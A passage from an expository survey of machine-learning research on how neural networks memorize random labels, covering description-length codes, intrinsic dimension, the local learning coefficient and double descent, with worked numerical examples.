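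To test whether the network benefits from this information, Becker and colleagues added a penalty that trained the features to make the head fail. Test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. It fell on CIFAR-100, with a different network, and did not improve when they trained the transformer on small parts of ImageNet. They suggest that memorizing individual images helps when a class has few examples, because a new image may resemble one unusual training image and little else. With more examples, they suggest, the network can learn the common features well, and memorizing individual details mostly hurts accuracy.

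The penalty also changed where the network memorized labels. Applying it only to the last layer made random labels easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that networks memorize noise in their last layers. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports no consensus on where memorization happens, and cites work that found the responsible units scattered across the whole network.

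### Twenty networks, one set of random labels

Another test of the lookup-table idea is how a memorizing network labels images outside its training set. If it gives each new image the label of the closest training image, under some measure of similarity that the architecture and data determine, then networks trained separately on the same random labels should make the same predictions.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with identical random labels and identical settings. Only the starting weights differed. They trained 20 more on the true labels and another 20 on random pixels, where independent noise replaced every image. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

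JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the set of probabilities that network m gives to the ten classes, p̄ is the average of these probabilities over all M networks, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If two networks each give probability 1 to a different class, their individual entropies are zero but their average is an even split with an entropy of one bit, so the divergence is one bit. If both spread their probability over several classes in the same way, the divergence is zero.

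With true labels, disagreement between networks with different starting weights stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Their predictions for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Disagreement was even greater with random pixels.

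Gu and Tresp had reported the same contrast with four networks, using a different method. They generated images that strongly activated one class in one network and checked how the others responded. Networks trained on true labels responded alike even when their architectures differed, while networks trained on random labels responded differently from one another.

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed nearest-neighbor table, but each network might still use its own lookup, with a similarity measure that depends on its starting weights. I think Attri and Guth go further than the evidence when they suggest that networks seem to use no inductive bias at all to memorize arbitrary labels.

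Networks trained on random labels disagreed with each other somewhat less than they would have if each had picked a class independently, whereas networks trained on random pixels disagreed almost that much. Maennel and colleagues also show that networks trained on random labels share structure in their early layers.

Agreement between networks trained on true labels does not prove that they found a compact algorithm. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a deep network built entirely from lookup tables that generalized on a two-class version of MNIST, and Gu and Tresp note that the network's results varied little from run to run.

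### How many passes it takes

Attri and Guth also measured how long memorization takes. They trained networks on sets of 3,125 to 50,000 examples and recorded t₉₅, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy. Each pass shows every example once, so this is also the number of times the network sees each example. With n examples, the results fitted

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

The constant a is the number of passes that the formula approaches as the training set grows. The constant b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. With b set to 75,000, the term b/n is 24 passes for 3,125 examples and 1.5 passes for 50,000:

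| Training data | a | Passes, 3,125 examples | Passes, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34.3 | 11.8 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53.4 | 30.9 |

With true labels, it is unsurprising that the network needs fewer passes as the training set grows, since each new image of a frog helps it label other frogs, but the same fall is odd with random labels. If the network stored each pair of image and label independently, the number of passes would stay constant as the set grew. If storing one pair left less room for the others, the number would rise. Shared features of natural images cannot be the whole explanation, because the fall also appears with random pixels.

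Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of examples shown, an + b. The constant b is about 75,000 examples, or about 700 steps at the 108 examples per step used for these networks. The smaller the training set, the more passes it takes to reach 700 steps. After that, each additional random label takes about 35 showings, however many others there are. On this reading, the network goes through a shared start-up phase and then stores labels at a steady rate, which is closer to a lookup table than the falling number of passes suggests.

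Attri and Guth do not settle what the mechanism is. In a second set of runs, they increased the batch size and step size along with the number of examples, so that the number of steps per pass stayed the same. The fall persisted for random labels. This rules out a start-up effect that depends only on the number of steps as the explanation, but not one that depends on how far the steps move the weights, since the steps were also larger. With random pixels, the networks trained on the three largest sets failed to memorize them completely within 100 passes.

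The formula summarizes five runs, one at each dataset size, using two fitted constants. It also conflicts with an earlier result. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more passes through the data as the dataset grew, and that the increase was much larger when noise replaced some of the images. They used a different architecture and trained to 100% accuracy, but it isn't clear what explains the conflict.

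### Simplest feature first

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) show in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that learning simple patterns before noise need not lead to a compact algorithm. They built datasets in which several features of varying simplicity predict the label. They call a feature simpler if the boundary between the two classes needs fewer straight pieces, or cuts. A linear feature needs one cut, with positive values in one class and negative values in the other. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the line, so seven slabs need six cuts.

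When both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied entirely on the linear one. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features left accuracy unchanged. This held even with one linear feature and 249 slab features, although the networks learned the slabs perfectly when the linear feature was absent. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more rigorously for such networks.

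Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a one above a photograph of a truck, and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. Networks with four standard architectures used only the digit. One of the architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but when the digit was present, swapping the photographs made no difference.

In the most telling experiment, added noise limited the simpler, linear feature to predicting at most 95% of the labels, while seven-slab features predicted all of them. A network with 200 hidden units reached 99.8% accuracy on the training set and 94.9% on the test set, and its accuracy again fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. The linear feature alone cannot account for 99.8% training accuracy, so the network had presumably memorized most of the exceptions, although a single slab feature would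 have predicted every label.

With enough data, the slab rule has a shorter description than the linear rule and its growing list of exceptions, so the account by Marty and colleagues predicts that a learner that minimizes description length will eventually switch to it. The networks in this experiment didn't switch, even though they had enough data to learn the slabs on their own. This may not contradict the theory, because Marty and colleagues measure a model's complexity relative to the learner, and a rule with a short written description can be complex for a network trained by SGD. Still, the result means that an early bias toward simple rules can keep a network from finding the shorter solution later in training.

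## How many bits it takes to describe a trained network

Test accuracy is weak evidence of compression, since a kernel method that keeps every training image can come close to Inception on CIFAR-10. A more direct test is to count the fewest bits that a sender who has the images and their labels would need to transmit every label exactly to a receiver who has only the images. Without a model, each label takes 3.32 bits because there are ten classes, for a total of 199 kilobits for the 60,000 training images of MNIST and 166 kilobits for the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. A network compresses the labels only if it brings the total below this, including the bits needed to describe the network.

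### Two ways to convey a model

A two-part code sends the model first, then the labels encoded using the model. Its length is the sum given earlier, L(p) plus the bits for the labels.

A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") transmits the labels one at a time, without sending the model. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and random seed. The network gives each possible label of the first image a probability, and the sender encodes the correct label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it. Both sides then train on that label and repeat the process for the next image. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network as the sender. The code length is the total number of bits, so it is shorter when the network predicts each label well from the earlier ones.

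Suppose eight photographs all show cats, the possible labels are "cat" and "dog", and the model ignores the pictures and has one parameter, the share of cats. A plain list takes 8 bits. In a two-part code, the sender states the number of cats, which is one of nine values from 0 to 8 and so takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The share is then 100% and the labels cost nothing more. In a prequential code, both sides can estimate the chance of a cat as (cats so far + 1) / (labels so far + 2). The eight labels then get the probabilities

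1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7, 7/8, 8/9

The number of bits per label falls from 1 for the first to 0.17 for the last. The fractions multiply to 1/9, so the total is again 3.17 bits. With four cats and four dogs, the two-part code takes 11.17 bits and the prequential code takes 9.30, both more than the plain list.

A prequential code has no separate section for the model, but it gives a rough estimate of how many bits the model takes to describe. The estimate is the total length of the code minus the bits the labels would take for someone who already had the final model. In the example with eight cats, the code takes 3.17 bits in total. The final model gives "cat" a probability of 9/10, so the eight labels would take 1.22 bits with its help, which leaves 1.95 bits for learning the model. By this measure, a model takes few bits to describe if the network can learn it from few examples.

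### What real labels cost

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes on the two image collections:

| Code | MNIST labels, kilobits | CIFAR-10 labels, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Two-part, after pruning or rounding the parameters | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
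| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 |

(The two-part figures come from earlier publications and count only the parameters. One table in the paper gives 22.2 for the variational code on MNIST.)

The prequential code needs about 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, using networks that reach 99.5% and 93.3% test accuracy, so these networks are far less wasteful than they would seem from the two-part codes alone. Any code length is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, so a long code is not evidence that no short one exists.

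Retraining after every label would take too long, so on CIFAR-10 Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10 labels, then 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960, and encoded each block with the network trained on everything before it. Large networks predict poorly when trained on only the first few blocks. The best one, with 13 convolutional layers, predicted new labels worse than uniform guessing until it had seen about 1,000 examples, and its total code length fell below that of the plain list only after about 5,000. Switching to a smaller model or to uniform guesses for the early blocks saved more than 10 kilobits.

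The variational code is a more economical kind of two-part code, which avoids spending bits on precision that a network doesn't need. Suppose a parameter can take 1,024 values and the network works equally well with any of 256 of them. Specifying one value takes 10 bits, but the sender can use the free choice among the 256 to carry 8 bits of some other message, so the net cost is 2 bits. In general, sender and receiver agree on a starting distribution α over parameters, the sender trains a distribution β, and the length is

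KL(β‖α) + the average over β of Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where KL(β‖α) measures how far β has moved from α, in bits.

Blier and Ollivier trained β to minimize this total, but the total was still about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and six times as long on MNIST. The method also favored small networks, which reached only 61.6% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They are not sure why the total was so long, but they suggest some possible reasons. Training may not have found the best β. They also gave each parameter an independent bell curve, which may describe the set of good networks poorly, since the best value of one parameter depends on the others. Even an exact version of the method might need more bits than the prequential code. They doubt that the choice of α matters much, because several choices gave similar results.

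Ordinary training, which doesn't penalize description length, thus led to shorter codes than a method designed to minimize it. So a short code doesn't by itself show that training was minimizing description length.

### Why memorizing random labels saves nothing

Blier and Ollivier use the counting argument given earlier to prove that random labels almost never have a code much shorter than the plain list, even if the code uses the images. This holds even for a network with 100% training accuracy. In a two-part code, the labels need no extra bits once the receiver has the network, but the network itself must then take at least 166 kilobits to send. In a prequential code, memorizing the earlier labels doesn't help predict the next one, and confident predictions make the code longer. If a network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the code uses 6.0 bits per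 random label on average, compared with 3.32 for a uniform guess.

If sender and receiver share the images, the training program and the seed, 166 kilobits is also an upper limit, because the labels then determine the trained network. The description length of a network that has memorized random CIFAR-10 labels is therefore close to 166 kilobits, even if its parameters occupy tens of millions of bits.

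A network that SGD has trained to reproduce 50,000 random labels must contain information about them, so Blier and Ollivier go too far when they write that such a network has no information in its parameters. Their evidence comes from variational training on MNIST, which penalizes each bit stored in the parameters. With true labels, about half of the code length was information in the parameters. With random labels, the network stored nothing and its predictions became uniform, because storing a random label takes at least as many bits as it saves. SGD memorizes random labels because it has no such penalty.

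### How many directions training needs

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, counted adjustable directions instead of bits. They started from a random setting θ₀ of all D parameters, drew a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trained only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension. In one toy problem, 1,000 parameters are split into ten groups, and the parameters in each group only have to add up to a given sum. There are ten conditions to meet, so ten directions are enough.

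The figures for MNIST are:

| Training data | Network | Parameters | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| True labels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Pixels shuffled by one fixed rule | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Pixels shuffled by one fixed rule | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Shuffled labels | Fully connected, larger | 959,610 | 190,000 |

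The larger network also needed about 750 directions for true labels, so shuffling the labels raised the number about 250-fold. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the 90% refers to accuracy on held-out images when the labels are true. With shuffled labels, held-out accuracy stays at chance, so the 90% refers to the training images instead. A network can classify 90% of new digits correctly without fitting the most unusual training examples.

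Smaller sets of shuffled labels took more directions per label: 3.8 for 50,000 images, 5.2 for 25,000 and 18 for 5,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the network builds some shared machinery for memorizing. The totals fit that idea, since they are consistent with a large fixed number of directions plus a roughly constant number per label. Going from 5,000 to 25,000 labels added 40,000 directions, and going from 25,000 to 50,000 added 60,000, so each extra label took 2.0 to 2.4. Attri and Guth's measurements suggest a similar pattern, with a start-up phase and a steady storage rate. With only three dataset sizes, the evidence for a fixed number plus a constant rate is tentative.

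The intrinsic dimension can be a very loose measure of description length. At 32 bits each, 190,000 numbers take 6.1 million bits, about 37 times as many as a plain list of the labels, and the 750 numbers take 24,000 bits. Coarser rounding might shrink the two figures by different amounts. Li and colleagues say that the intrinsic dimension gives only an upper bound on description length and that they can't tell how tight the bound is.

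The experiment also shows only that a solution with a short description exists. Training found it because the experimenters restricted it to 750 directions. Ordinary SGD can move in all 199,210 and may reach a solution that takes far more numbers to specify. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of parameters varied 24-fold, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33. Extra parameters therefore add many more solutions without requiring many more directions to find one.

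### When more data pays for a longer model

Marty and colleagues used prequential code lengths to predict what a network will learn. If model 1 costs L₁ bits to describe and c₁ bits per label to use, and model 2 has a higher description cost L₂ but a lower cost c₂ per label, model 2 gives the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

The networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one setting, the digit's shape determined the label and its color matched the label 75% of the time. A model that uses only color leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect model of shape leaves none. If the shape model took 1,000 more bits to describe than the color model (an illustrative figure), it would give a shorter combined description of the model and labels after about 1,230 examples. The networks did rely on color when data were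 scarce and on shape when data were plentiful.

In a second setting, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a perfect model of shape still needed 0.61 bits to encode each label. They also put one of 100 arbitrary patterns in a column of pixels at the edge of each image. A network that memorized which color went with which label for each pattern could predict every label, including the flipped ones. With more data, the networks relied less on shape and more on the memorized patterns. More data can therefore favor memorization if what the network memorizes keeps recurring, unlike a random label attached to a single photograph.

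To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one kind of feature was informative, and computed that feature's description length from the learning curve. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though the theory predicts a sudden switch. They were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the competing features were artificially separate.

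The correlation is impressive, but it depends on measuring a feature's length by how much data the same kind of network needs to learn it. The experiment shows that networks balance this length against accuracy much as an ideal compressor would. It doesn't show that they favor procedures that are short as computer programs but hard to learn from examples, as a search routine might be.

### Description length and the shape of the loss

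Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured the complexity of language models with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Take a trained network and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

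ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If many nearby settings work about equally well, λ is small and the sender needs only about λ log₂(1/ε) bits to specify one of them.

For two parameters with a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter doesn't affect the loss, the disc becomes a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. At ε = 1/256, specifying a good enough setting takes about 8 bits in the first case and 4 in the second.

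Classical statistics assumes that every parameter matters, which makes λ half the number of parameters. Describing a model fitted to n examples then takes about half the number of parameters times log₂ n bits, which would be 12.9 million bits for a network the size of Inception on CIFAR-10. Urdshals and colleagues prove that when some parameters are redundant, there is a two-part code for which the leading term of the description length is only λ log n. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

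They tested the link on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the precision the model needed with its estimated λ. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of about 0.98. Compressing the models by simplifying their weight matrices gave a similar but looser relationship.

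The estimates of λ are useful mainly for comparing stages in the training of one model. They depend on the settings of the estimation method, and for these models they were in the hundreds, which the researchers consider unrealistic. If those values were correct, a model with a billion parameters would need far less than a thousandth of a bit per parameter. Later experiments on language models produced a better estimate of storage per parameter by using random strings, whose information content is known exactly.

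In most of the Pythia models, λ rose steadily during training and the models became harder to compress. This seems inconsistent with the idea that training keeps shortening the description of what a model already does. It fits better with a trade-off like the one Marty and colleagues describe, in which a model starts simple and becomes more complex where that lowers the loss. Networks that memorize modular addition before learning an algorithm for it, discussed below, may be an exception. Like the other measures in this section, λ is also relative to the architecture. PARITY, for example, can be written as a short program, but it counts as complex for a transformer because only a tiny volume of the transformer's parameter settings implements it.

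### Short descriptions without selection

Even a tight code would not show that training selected a network for its short description. Given the images, the training program and the seed, a network never takes more bits to describe than its training labels do, and the real CIFAR-10 labels take at most 34.6 kilobits. Anything that a short program computes from those labels has a short description too, including a lookup table. The two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues constructed is an example, since a short program can calculate its weights from the images and labels. With real labels, it therefore has a description of about 35 kilobits, although its predictions away from the training images are meaningless. (Wilson's guarantee doesn't apply to it, because that guarantee requires a code fixed before anyone sees the training set, and this description uses the training images.)

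In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examine the regret, the part of a prequential code's length that researchers attribute to the model. Because the code encodes only labels and never explicitly encodes parameters, treating the regret as the model's description length is only a heuristic. They prove that under certain conditions the average regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters. The proof describes the parameters with a code that gives short descriptions to networks the training procedure often produces when the images are fixed and the labels vary, so it isn't an independent standard of simplicity for judging that procedure. The conditions also fail under strong memorization, when the parameters nearly identify the training labels, so the theorem doesn't cover the random-label case.

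Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on test error, but as stated it is vacuous for deterministic training. The bound must include the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and these alone raise it to 100% error. Their experimental result is more informative. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. This correlation is partly due to how a prequential code is defined, since it adds up a network's losses on examples it has not yet trained on. Blier and Ollivier likewise attribute the code's efficiency to generalization at each stage.

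Testing whether SGD prefers networks with short descriptions would require comparing the networks it finds with others that fit the same labels. If nearly all of those other networks had equally short descriptions, SGD would produce the same code lengths without any such preference.

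## Double descent in networks large enough to fit noise

Researchers can also compare solutions that fit the same labels by increasing the network's size. Above a certain size, every network fits its training set perfectly. If test error keeps falling as networks grow past that size, some perfect fits must generalize better than others, and training must produce these more often in larger networks.

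### The classical curve and the second fall

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. When error is squared and averaged over possible training sets, its avoidable part splits into bias and variance. Bias here means the error of the average prediction, not inductive bias. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one training set to another. A model with too few parameters can't represent the pattern and has high bias, while one with too many fits chance features of its training set and has high variance, so the best size is in between.

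Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the curve can continue past the right-hand side of the U. They called the full shape double descent. Their clearest case uses random Fourier features, which are fixed random waves computed from the pixels of an image. Training adjusts only the weight on each wave, and when many sets of weights fit the data, it picks the set with the smallest norm. On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error fell and then rose along the U to a peak at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model could first fit every digit exactly. At the peak it had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, and a kernel method equivalent to infinitely many features did best.

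Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve. Each digit has ten target outputs, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would take around a billion parameters, and Belkin and colleagues conclude that the classical U-shaped curve is still the right guide for many ImageNet networks. The parameter count is only a rough estimate, since the convolutional networks that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested could fit more real-labeled images than they had parameters.

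None of this was entirely new. Wilson traces the second descent back to work by Opper and others in 1989.

### Size, training time and number of examples

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same shape in modern networks. They trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes, after giving 15% of the training images a random wrong label that stayed fixed. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error reached zero, and fell again.

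"Deep Double Descent" reports a similar pattern over training time. When a large ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, its test error fell, rose as the network approached a perfect fit to the training data, then fell again. A medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data, had test error that fell and then rose, so it did best if training stopped early. A small network improved throughout. Arpit and colleagues had seen accuracy peak and then decline as networks memorized noise, and these results show that it can recover if the network is large enough and training goes on long enough. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than the first minimum.

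In the third form of double descent, adding training examples can make test performance worse. Some sizes of transformer had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples of German-to-English translation than after training on 4,000. These networks could easily fit the smaller set, but the larger set brought them close to their threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) reports the same effect in a far simpler model.

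To cover all three forms, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as

the largest n for which average training error on n examples is at most ε

with ε set to 0.1 in practice. They conjecture that raising this number lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may do either when the two are close. Wider networks and longer training raise it. Wrong labels and data augmentation lower it, which explains why both moved the peak toward larger networks. Rademacher complexity can't account for that shift because it ignores the real labels and the training procedure. The conjecture doesn't say how far is far enough, though, which makes it hard to refute.

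Added noise mattered a great deal:

| Data and network | Wrong labels added | Peak as size grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer convolutional network, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer convolutional network, SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
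| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer convolutional network | None | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

None of the networks tested without added label noise got worse and then better during training, so the evidence for double descent during training comes entirely from corrupted labels. On harder tasks, test error does peak as network size increases, even with unaltered labels. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, test error usually leveled off near the threshold, although the five-layer network did show a peak when trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, instead of SGD.

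Nakkiran and colleagues think wrong labels stand in for any mismatch between the data and what a model can represent. If a pseudorandom generator had produced the wrong labels, an ideal classifier could predict them all, but the networks would behave just as they do with truly random ones. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise raises the peak in test error and moves it toward larger models, and that deep networks don't always show a peak.

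*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) also reports improvement beyond the threshold. Test accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% for a network 93 times as overparameterized, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from about 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0%. These comparisons start at the worst point of the curve, so they don't show that the largest network beats the best one below the threshold.

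### Why extra parameters can make noise less harmful

At the threshold there is roughly one way to fit the data, and fitting even a few wrong labels can ruin the model's predictions everywhere else. A linear model with two training examples shows this. Suppose the correct output is always 1, but noise has changed the second example's label to 0.5. The first input is (1, 1, 1) and the second is (1, 1.1, −1). The model can use one, two or all three of the numbers in each input, with one weight for each, and we test it on the new input (1, 1.5, 1).

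| Weights available | Fitted weights | Sum of squared weights | Prediction (correct answer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6, −5 | 61 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.36, 0.37, 0.27 | 0.34 | 1.18 |

With one weight, the model can't fit both labels, so it predicts a value between them. With two, exactly one pair of weights fits, and the weights have to be large to turn a difference of 0.1 between the inputs into a difference of 0.5 in the output. With three, infinitely many solutions fit, and the table gives the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Gradient descent on a linear model finds this minimum-norm solution if the weights start at zero, for the reason given earlier for kernel methods.

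The effect of adding still more weights is easiest to see with a single observation. Let the input be (1, …, 1), with d entries, and the target 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it. Gradient descent from zero raises all the weights equally, so each ends at 1/d, and the squared norm is

d × (1/d)² = 1/d

A model with one weight has a squared norm of 1, and a model with 100 weights has a squared norm of 0.01, because the solution can be spread more thinly over more weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give the same reason for the general case in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

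Suppose noise made the target too high by e. Each weight is then too high by e/d. On the training input these errors add up to e, so the model has memorized the noise completely. On a new input whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error is e/√d, or a tenth of e with 100 weights. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when it happens. One requirement is that directions that hardly matter for prediction greatly outnumber the training examples, so that the fitted noise can be spread across them with little effect on predictions.

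Spreading can dilute the signal too. If the correct rule used only the first number of the input, its weight should be 1, but the model would give it 1/d. Hastie and colleagues weigh the two effects for inputs that vary equally in every direction. With γ parameters per example, γ greater than 1, the avoidable error in a large problem approaches

‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

where β is the list of true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term comes from bias and grows with γ, while the second is variance and shrinks. For ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the total is 10.5 at γ = 1.1, 3.5 at γ = 2 and 4.6 at γ = 10. The second descent is real, but a model with ten examples for every parameter would have an error of only 0.11. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalize better. They do in another model that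 Hastie and colleagues analyze, where the inputs are many noisy readings of a few hidden quantities. There each new input adds information, and the error keeps falling as the model grows, much as it does in large neural networks.

It is unclear how far this explains deep networks. In Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models, the weight norm peaked at the threshold and then fell, as the theory predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues found that letting five ResNets vote helped most near the threshold. This fits an explanation based on variance, because voting averages out differences between networks. But rigorous results still cover only linear, random-feature and kernel models, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

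### A smaller norm is not a shorter description

Belkin and colleagues describe the preference for small norms as a form of Occam's razor, where "simple" means smooth. In the one-observation model, this kind of simplicity has little to do with description length. "Every weight is 1/d" is no shorter with 100 weights than with one, although the squared norm is 100 times smaller. The solution (1, 0, …, 0) is about as easy to describe but has a larger norm. A solution can also have a small norm and a long description. If we raise a random half of the 100 weights by 10% and lower the other half by 10%, they still add up to 1 and the squared norm grows by only 1%, but specifying which weights went up takes about 96 bits.

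In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 15% of the 50,000 labels changed at random, recording which labels are wrong and what they became takes about 1.09 bits per label, or 54 kilobits in all. By the counting argument, a network that reproduces every training label almost certainly needs about that many bits to describe, even for someone who already has the images and the correct labels. This minimum is the same for a network at the threshold and one far beyond it. Larger networks therefore still store the list of exceptions, and test error falls a second time because they store it in a way that does less damage to their predictions on other images.

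Wilson nevertheless argues that larger networks have a stronger bias toward compression, and that after training they can take less memory to store than smaller ones. Part of the evidence is effective dimensionality,

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction and α is a constant. N roughly counts the directions that the data pin down. For ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, it rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error. Wilson also cites error bounds based on compressed size that follow the second descent.

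This is some support for a link with description length in deep networks, though the minimum-norm mechanism doesn't provide it. In the one-observation model, the only nonzero λ is d, so N is d/(d + α), which rises slightly as the model grows. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) make the same objection about linear regression in general in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. N does fall in Wilson's example of a linear model, so its behavior seems to depend on how one sets up the features. The falling norm is therefore not enough to support Hubinger's claim, discussed later, that larger models are simpler.

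### From single examples to general features

To see whether a network near the threshold is using a table, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked inside very small networks at the AI company Anthropic. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten are nonzero. The network squeezes the list into two numbers and tries to rebuild it:

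h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Because h has only two numbers, we can plot each training example as a point on a plane. After training on a small dataset, each example sat at its own corner of a regular polygon. The directions that W assigned to the 10,000 features looked scattered, with no clear pattern. The network had stored each example separately, as a lookup table would. On a large dataset, the directions for five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other features. Those five directions are useful for any input that contains the features, including inputs the network wasn't trained on.

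In between, the model neither cleanly stored examples nor cleanly represented features, and average test loss had a bump. So in this model the double-descent peak marks a change from storing examples to representing features. The peak appeared even without wrong labels, because two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without some error.

Two outside researchers replicated the results. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found it too, but the general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Nobody could explain the discrepancy.

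Jermyn also tested two explanations for the switch. The first was that the network needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the others. Changing how often features occurred moved the switch, which came when each feature had appeared about ten times, or at about 10,000 examples for features that appear once per 1,000. This pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden numbers. The second explanation was that weight decay limits capacity by keeping the weights too small to separate more examples. Stronger weight decay should then have made the switch happen with fewer examples, but it made no difference.

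This is evidence that a lookup-like solution can be replaced by a general one even when the network has enough capacity for the first, though this network is too simple to run any multi-step algorithm. A network can also store memorized examples and general features together. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, that example got its own direction in the network, replacing one of the five general features.

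### When the peak disappears

Nakkiran and colleagues found that most of their double descent peaks vanished when they stopped each run at its lowest test error. This agrees with their conjecture, since a network that stops early never reaches the threshold. ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with true labels were an exception. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) dispute that longer training acts like a larger model. They trace the rise and fall of test error during training to parts of the network that learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped curve. When they adjusted the step sizes of different layers to compensate, the second descent disappeared and early stopping gave better results.

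Weight decay works as well. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, study it in linear regression, where λ multiplies the sum of squared weights. For d inputs that vary equally in every direction, the best setting is

λ = dσ² / ‖β‖²

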